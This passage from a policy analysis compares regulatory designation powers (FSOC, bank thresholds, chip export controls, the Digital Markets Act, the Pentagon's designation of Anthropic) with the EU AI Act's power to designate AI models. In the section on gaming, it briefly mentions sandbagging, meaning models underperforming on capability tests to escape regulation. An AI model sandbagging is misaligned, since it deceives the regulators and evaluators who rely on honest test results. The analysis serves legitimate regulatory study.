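GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, got its designation removed by shrinking. By GE's figures, it cut its assets from $549 billion to $265 billion and its consumer loans from $72 billion to $4 billion. FSOC found that it had also reduced its short-term funding by 86 percent. In June 2016 FSOC voted unanimously to withdraw the designation, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016).

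The Federal Reserve had helped by postponing some of GE Capital's new requirements until January 2018, which the Bipartisan Policy Center called a kind of "suspended designation". This was sensible, because the company had little use for new systems in a business it was selling. General Electric also had commercial reasons to return to manufacturing, so designation was not the only reason for the sale. Still, the power worked as it should, because the company changed what had made it dangerous and FSOC could check the change against its accounts.

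The case for releasing Prudential is much less convincing. Its total assets grew between its designation and its release. FSOC published a 66-page explanation, but the Congressional Research Service found that much of the evidence either contradicted the conclusion or was blacked out. FSOC's membership had also changed since the designation, and this change was clearer than any in Prudential itself.

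FSOC designated the whole of GE Capital, so the company could not have escaped designation by closing one lending business and opening another. The European Commission designates individual AI models, so a developer could withdraw a designated model and release a slightly different one below the compute threshold. The Commission might then have to start the designation process again. It could reduce this risk by stating in its decision that the designation also covers later versions of the model, though the developer would probably dispute what counts as a version.

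### The guidance changes with the president

FSOC has rewritten its guidance twice since 2012 and is now doing so again. The law itself has not changed in any important way.

| | 2012 guidance | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance and framework | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must FSOC first try to regulate the risky activity across all firms? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must it weigh costs against benefits? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
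| Does it assess how likely distress is? | It said it would assess vulnerability | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a threat? | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

The 2019 guidance, from Trump's first term, made designation a last resort. It also adopted Collyer's MetLife ruling on cost as policy, although that ruling did not bind other courts. The Biden administration removed these requirements in November 2023. This made the process of designation easier but left designations more vulnerable to challenge in court, since the next company to sue would have cited the MetLife case.

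In March 2026 FSOC proposed to bring most of the 2019 guidance back, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explains. The council's vote was unanimous. CREFC's *FSOC Proposes Changes to Nonbank “Systemically Important” Designation* reports that Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said it was appropriate to set the bar "very high". In summer 2025, business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce had asked the Treasury Secretary to repeal the 2023 version, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

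The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), would also give a company or its existing regulators a chance to fix a problem before FSOC designates the company, generally within 180 days. This would work well for a company like GE Capital but less well in a fast-moving crisis, though FSOC would keep its emergency powers. FSOC admits that trying other remedies first and analysing costs may delay its response to a threat that designation would deal with better. It also estimates that companies will spend a total of 20 hours a year preparing information for it, based on one company responding. That seems low, given that MetLife produced more than 20,000 pages.

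At its meeting on 15 July 2026, FSOC heard a presentation on the public comments on the new guidance and said it would keep working on the text, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). An account of the next meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), lists votes on the budget and the minutes but none on the guidance. The 2023 version therefore appears to remain in force, although the administration does not want to use it.

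### Why designation stopped

There is no public record of FSOC starting to consider any company for designation since 2014. Its committee on designations is supposed to meet every quarter. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, because FSOC had not selected a company. The inspectors suggested changing the charter so that the committee has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review.

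Steven Mnuchin, Treasury Secretary in Trump's first term, said in 2019 that designation had encouraged companies to reduce their risks, and called it good news that none remained designated. GE Capital's case supports his argument, but Prudential's does not, and the largest nonbank companies have mostly grown since 2018. The Congressional Research Service finds more support for the view that designation became politically untenable. Four companies were too few, because each could complain that its competitors had escaped designation. Three of the four were insurers, so the industry could present designation as a federal takeover of a business that Congress had left to the states. The Federal Reserve also never finished general rules for designated companies, so it could not clearly show what good designation did.

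The slower a designation is, the more likely its opponents can wait for a change of administration. The Biden administration took almost three years to replace the 2019 guidance, which left it 14 months in office. MetLife's case took 17 months from the first notice to the final vote, so even a review that reached the third stage on the day FSOC approved the new guidance could easily have outlasted the administration.

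The designations FSOC made under its other power have lasted much longer. In 2012 it designated eight payment and clearing systems, which transfer money or settle trades between financial firms, and all eight were still designated in late 2025. The Congressional Research Service attributes the lack of controversy to two things: the systems kept their existing regulators, and their new duties resembled the old ones. That is encouraging for the AI Act, because the AI Office oversees both tiers. This history also suggests that the Commission should designate similar models together where it can, so that no single developer has the strongest case that it was treated unfairly.

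### The bank threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

The $50 billion threshold covered banks automatically, so regulators did not need to designate them. Smaller regional banks complained that this put them in the same group as banks forty times their size. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked the Senate to raise the threshold and argued that his own bank posed no systemic risk.

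In 2018, Congress raised the threshold for stricter rules to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply those rules to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion if it found this necessary for financial stability or the banks' own safety. It could do so by a general rule or by an order aimed at a single bank, which gave it something close to a designation power over banks just below the new threshold.

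The Federal Reserve used its discretion mainly to relax the rules. In 2019 it divided large banks into four categories by size and a few other measures, and put most banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets in the category with the lightest rules. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to more than $211 billion two years later. The Federal Reserve measured size as an average over four quarters and then gave banks time to adapt, so the company would not have faced its first official stress test until 2024.

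The bank failed on 10 March 2023. It had about $209 billion in assets, 16 percent below the new threshold and more than four times the old one. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and when it sold some of them at a loss, its customers withdrew about $42 billion in a day. Two days after the failure, the government concluded that the collapse could endanger the whole system, even though the bank was below the threshold, and invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect all its depositors.

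The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, led by its vice chair Michael Barr and published in April 2023, blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that the 2019 changes had lowered standards, and that a shift in policy had made supervisors less willing to act. The earlier rules would have required the bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that the bank would have been about 9 percent short in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023.

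Those estimates do not show that the old rules would have saved it. Travis Hill, head of the agency that insures bank deposits, said the failure showed that banks cannot always sell securities fast enough to cover withdrawals (Ni, 2026, *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*). A bank that met the requirement in full might still have run out of cash when withdrawals came that fast. The official stress tests of the time also assumed that interest rates would fall in a recession, so they might have missed the problem. Barr, a Biden appointee, was partly judging the policy of his Republican predecessor. Another governor, Michelle Bowman, complained that the rest of the board had not reviewed his report before it came out.

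The stronger criticism is that supervisors already knew about many of the bank's problems. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve had the power to impose stricter standards on the bank and does not appear to have used it. In 2022, FSOC's annual report had also discussed the danger of rising interest rates, but regulators took no public action before the failures.

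### Accounts and capabilities

Financial regulators start with far better information than the AI Office has. US banks report their balance sheets every quarter, insurers file accounts with state regulators, and listed companies publish theirs. FSOC could screen a whole industry without requesting new data, and the law requires it to use existing information before demanding more. No comparable reports exist for AI capabilities, or even for the compute of models just below the EU's threshold.

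Financial reporting also has gaps. Vigna (2026), in *Even the Federal Reserve has trouble seeing into the nonbank black box*, points out that the Federal Reserve has limited information about nonbank lenders and private credit, even as banks lend more to them. Companies can also arrange their accounts for the reporting date. Before it collapsed, Lehman Brothers used short-term deals to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter. But accountants know how to measure a bank's assets, and auditors can check them afterwards more reliably than anyone can check an AI model's capabilities.

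Regular reporting would therefore help the AI Office more than another criterion for designation. A separate notification threshold at 10^25 operations could provide this reporting if developers also had to update their compute figures and test results every few months. The case of Silicon Valley Bank shows that reports are not enough when nobody has to act on them. The Federal Reserve had no deadline for deciding whether the bank still belonged in its lightest category after tripling in size, and did not have to explain keeping it there. The Commission could commit to deciding within a fixed time whether to designate any model whose test results matched those of upper-tier models, and to publishing its reasons if it declined.

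## What the cases share and where they differ

No regulator has yet designated an AI model for its capabilities, so the evidence on how these powers work comes mostly from chips, online platforms and finance.

| Power | What starts it | Who decides | Evidence needed | Time taken | Who can stop it | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: designate a model | Signs that it matches the most advanced models | Commission | A case under Annex XIII | No deadline and no case yet | EU courts, afterwards | No |
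| EU AI Act: change the threshold | Changes in technology | Commission | No set test | No change in three years | Parliament or Council | No |
| California, New York, Illinois: change the threshold | A yearly agency report | Legislature and governor | No set test | Nine months for California's original act | Either chamber or the governor | No |
| South Korea: change the threshold | A ministry draft | President | No set test | Ten weeks for the first decree | Courts, on narrow grounds | Only to set the first number |
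| US chip controls: change the limits | A redesigned chip | Bureau of Industry and Security | Technical analysis | 11 months after the A800 | Almost nobody outside the administration | Yes |
| US chip controls: letter to one company | Risk of a restricted use | Bureau of Industry and Security | The Bureau's own judgement | 17 months after the H20 | Almost nobody outside the administration | Yes, then softened |
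| Digital Markets Act: designate below the user numbers | Signs of an important gateway | Commission | A market investigation | 8 months for iPadOS | EU courts, afterwards | Once, with two cloud cases pending |
| Dodd-Frank Act: designate a financial company | A possible threat to financial stability | Two-thirds of FSOC, including the Treasury Secretary | Ten factors in the law | 17 months for MetLife | A federal court | Four times, never since 2014 |

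The chip figures start from the day a redesigned product became public. Apple and MetLife were not gaming the rules, so their figures measure how long the procedure took.

The H20 was easy to target for much the same reasons as iPadOS, so we can infer little from either case about an unfamiliar developer's model far below a threshold.

### Which kinds of gaming each power can catch

Lowering a threshold is effective against techniques that save a little compute. To catch a developer who needs only half the usual amount, a regulator has to halve the threshold, which also brings in every ordinary model between the old and new thresholds. For model expansion, the threshold would have to drop from 10^25 operations to 5 × 10^24, which is manageable. But in one of the distillation experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the student model needed a fiftieth of the usual compute. Catching it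 would require a threshold of 2 × 10^23, only twice the Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model. On their estimate for heavy inference, the threshold would have to fall to that minimum.

A regulator does better if it can also change what it measures. A lower interconnect limit would have caught the A800, but Nvidia could have responded with a chip with slightly slower links. Dropping interconnect speed from the rule closed that route. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes an older case in which the regulator kept its measure for too long. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, and the Clinton administration had to revise the number repeatedly as ordinary computers got faster. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. The European Commission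 can add benchmarks to the AI Act's compute test, but the American state agencies and South Korea's ministry have no equivalent power.

Designation can deal with distillation, expansion and heavy inference because the authority looks at what the model can do. It is weaker against sandbagging, models kept in-house and developers who replace their models quickly.

Neither power helps regulators find a model that nobody has reported. American chemicals law avoids this problem by requiring companies to get clearance before making any substance that isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of known substances. *Legal Considerations* suggests a similar definition for AI, which would cover models whose abilities regulators do not yet understand and exempt them as they become familiar. It would include an efficient model regardless of how much compute it used. But somebody would have to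 decide what counts as unfamiliar, and developers would presumably argue that their new models were similar to earlier ones.

### Four kinds of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions are bent toward the interests of the firms it regulates or of another interested party. Capture is hard to prove. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues cite political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's wishes even when that group has not captured anyone.

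Pressure to raise a threshold is the easiest kind to see. Companies asked the Commission to raise its threshold, the French and German governments joined them, and Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive asked the US Senate to raise a banking threshold. There were good arguments for some of these requests. A regulator can test them by asking whether the same people would also accept changes that bring efficient models under the rules.

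**Incumbents may also want duties that burden their rivals.** *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology firms promote their own internal practices as industry standards, knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to comply. The theory is plausible, because testing a model costs a small firm a larger share of its budget, but it fits the fight over the EU's threshold badly. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would defend the 10^25 threshold, whereas the industry paper asked for 10^26, which would exempt smaller developers first. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, observes that large firms have often exploited existing rules rather than asked for new barriers. Designation would give them a way to do that, since a leading developer could send the AI Office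 test results showing that a competitor's cheaper model belonged in the upper tier. The results might be accurate, and the AI Office should probably use them after checking whether the sender's own smaller models did just as well.

**Dependence on firms for information** is harder to observe. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how industry influences it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academic research and nine mentioned information management. The interviews collected opinions about what companies do and could not measure how much of it works.

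*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) directly examines whether businesses overwhelm officials with technical material. It analyses the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, the opposite of what we would expect if they were overwhelming officials in this way. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. A small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of the cases in which commenters cited their own work.

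Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how information capture happens. This is less reassuring about compute thresholds, because a regulator reviewing one needs unpublished figures on training runs and efficiency, which only the developers have and which a count of citations would miss. Companies can also present such figures in private meetings. Comments may also matter less than they seem to. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

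**Strategic disclosure** means timing the release of information to influence a review, for example by holding back an unusually efficient model. Nobody has documented this for AI, but Lehman Brothers' quarter-end accounting shows that firms do time their actions around a reporting date. Requiring developers to report every large training run within a few weeks of finishing it would make this harder, because reviewers could then see from the dates which developers had held back a result.

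### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Politicians can also distort how designations are used. In March 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its AI model, Claude. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

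On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide its services. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then ordered the designation and announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal decision on 3 March.

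The department relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief. Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lists similar dangers and ends with the broader phrase "otherwise manipulate".

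Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, set out the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that its terms gave it a veto over operations, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press.

Two courts reached opposite results. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). She found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach or change a model once the department has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining claim was that it could not trust the company. Lin held that this claim rested mainly on Anthropic's public criticism, and that the designation was therefore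 unlawful retaliation for speech. She also held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, sets out the reasoning. The majority read "manipulate" to mean controlling something skilfully, so a supplier could be a risk without any bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson objected that Congress had in mind "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce terms that the department considers unreasonable.

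The majority had a serious concern, because a military that depends on a product may suffer if the supplier restricts it, whatever the supplier's motive. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the same court had refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a conflict. But the department could have dealt with the majority's concern by buying from someone else. Henderson's point also seems right, because a definition that covers ordinary licensing terms hardly limits the Secretary.

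The different statutes only partly explain why the rulings conflict, because Lin also found two breaches of the Constitution and the appeals court found none. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The designation under the 2018 act therefore still stands.

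The power to decide who may supply the government is very different from classifying a model by capability. It applies to a company and its products however much compute they used. The evidence concerns what the supplier might do, and the penalty is exclusion. A model that the Commission designates under the AI Act stays on the market, but its developer takes on safety duties. Officials make that decision by comparing the model with others, and Annex XIII does not mention a developer's contract terms or opinions. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not take this form in Europe, which is true of the AI Act, at least on paper.

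The case still matters for anyone drafting an American power to designate models, because Congress would probably give that power to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the same president. A designation made to punish a company would be easier to expose if the criteria depended on test results that outsiders could reproduce. Criteria based on whether officials trust the developer would not offer that protection.

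### Who should decide which models the law covers

One objection to both powers is that they let officials decide whom the law regulates. Voters can remove legislators who write a bad rule, but they cannot directly remove the staff of the AI Office. *Legal Considerations* raises the same objection to very broad definitions, which would leave unelected officials to choose which models count as "frontier".

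Supporters can reply that legislators still choose the criteria and officials only apply them. A fixed threshold also favours some developers over others. While it stays at 10^25, a developer that is good at distillation escapes the upper tier, and a less efficient competitor with an equally capable model does not. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold also covers firms that legislators never had in mind. Officials usually have to give reasons for designating a model, but nobody has to give reasons for either of these results.

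This reply works well for threshold revision, because a new number treats everyone alike and elected politicians can often block it. For designation, it depends on how much the criteria restrict the official. "Equivalent to the most advanced models" is vague in borderline cases, but it would be hard to apply to a mediocre model. FSOC's test, whether a company's distress "could pose a threat" to financial stability, leaves more discretion, and the phrase "otherwise manipulate" apparently leaves even more. Legislators who want to control designation should therefore focus on the definition. They could, for example, specify how many leading models to compare a suspected model with, and whether matching them in one dangerous field is enough.

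### What safeguards cost in speed

Most safeguards take less time than regulators and companies have spent on them in practice. The estimates below are rough.

| Safeguard | Experience so far | Likely delay to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | FSOC published its guidance two years after Congress created the power | None once the criteria exist |
| Written reasons | The Pentagon's memorandum took one working day, and a court found it baseless | Two or three weeks for a proper comparison of test results |
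| A hearing | MetLife's exchanges with FSOC lasted 14 months | About a month if the company replies in writing |
| Independent experts | An alert from the AI Act's panel needs 31 votes out of 60 | Weeks, or longer if they wait for a meeting |
| Fixed review dates | FSOC must review each designation every year | None, but staff must reassess old cases |
| Expiry of emergency decisions | US chip letters have no expiry date | None at first, then a deadline for a full decision |
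| Court review | ByteDance waited eight months, Zalando more than two years | None if the duties continue during the case |

MetLife's designation and the H20 letter each took 17 months, even though the Bureau of Industry and Security, unlike FSOC, did not have to hear the company first. Removing safeguards doesn't guarantee speed, because officials can take just as long to decide.

The delay matters because methods keep improving. If efficiency doubles every nine months, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3.7 in 17 months, but by only about 13 percent in eight weeks. With enough staff, the AI Office could send a developer its test results, wait a month for a written reply and publish a reasoned decision within eight weeks.

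American courts already expect something like this. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled on a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had publicly listed as a Chinese military company. Lin's order explains that the government must normally warn an organisation before labelling it a security risk, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing. The government can skip these steps only if it shows a specific need for urgency. Lin's example is a suspected terrorist group that could move its money if warned.

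For AI, the closest equivalent is a developer about to publish a model's weights. A month's notice might lead it to publish them sooner, and nobody could retrieve the copies. A regulator would have good reason to act first and hold the hearing afterwards. This argument is much weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, since delaying the duties by a month would make little difference.

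Officials will sometimes claim that a decision is urgent when it isn't. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit the Pentagon had rejected milder measures because it had to act quickly. Yet Hegseth had allowed up to six months to remove Claude from the department's systems, and the day after he signed the designation, Michael told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. An automatic expiry date, as proposed above for chip letters, would make officials justify such a decision properly or let it lapse.

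It also matters who reviews a designation. Defense Department rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used one from Michael, the negotiator. In June the department reconsidered its own designation and upheld it (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Having a different official assess the evidence adds almost no time and would probably do more good than a longer hearing before the same people.

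Court review is the hardest safeguard for officials to ignore, but it is slow. Anthropic won a preliminary order in California within a month but waited more than six months for the ruling in Washington. An AI model may be obsolete by then, so unless a judge suspends the decision at the start, courts protect a developer mainly by making officials more careful in the next case.

### Regulating companies instead of models

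A legislature could avoid much of this by regulating large developers instead of particular models. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Duties would apply to a company based on characteristics such as its spending on AI research and development, and would cover how it manages risk across all its work.

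This would stop a large company from escaping the rules by distilling a powerful in-house model into a small one, replacing one model with several, or moving compute from training to inference. The regulator could also ask about models that the company uses only internally. Companies would find it harder to hide a billion dollars of spending than to keep one training run under a limit, because auditors and investors look at their accounts.

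The main gap in Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is that it could miss a small company with a dangerous model. If the law covered only developers that spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research, a company spending half that would be exempt, although by Heim and Koessler's estimate it could afford the chips for several runs of 10^26 operations. A start-up could spend far less by distilling a rival's model. The approach is suited to a time when only the richest companies can reach the frontier, but as costs fall, more companies can reach any given level of capability.

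Companies can also game a spending threshold by putting research into a joint venture, accepting free computing from an investor, or recording researchers' pay under another heading. A law could count affiliates together and value donated computing at market prices, but regulators would then need to update those rules as well as the dollar figure. The dispute over the asset threshold for American banks was about a similar dollar figure.

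Regulating companies reduces the need for designation and threshold revision but doesn't remove it. The Digital Markets Act and the Dodd-Frank Act both regulate companies, yet both let officials designate firms case by case. For AI, regulating companies and designating models would work well together. The law could give large developers general duties and require them to report all their significant models, including those below the compute threshold. Regulators would then have fewer models to look for and could use designation mainly for unusually capable models from smaller firms.
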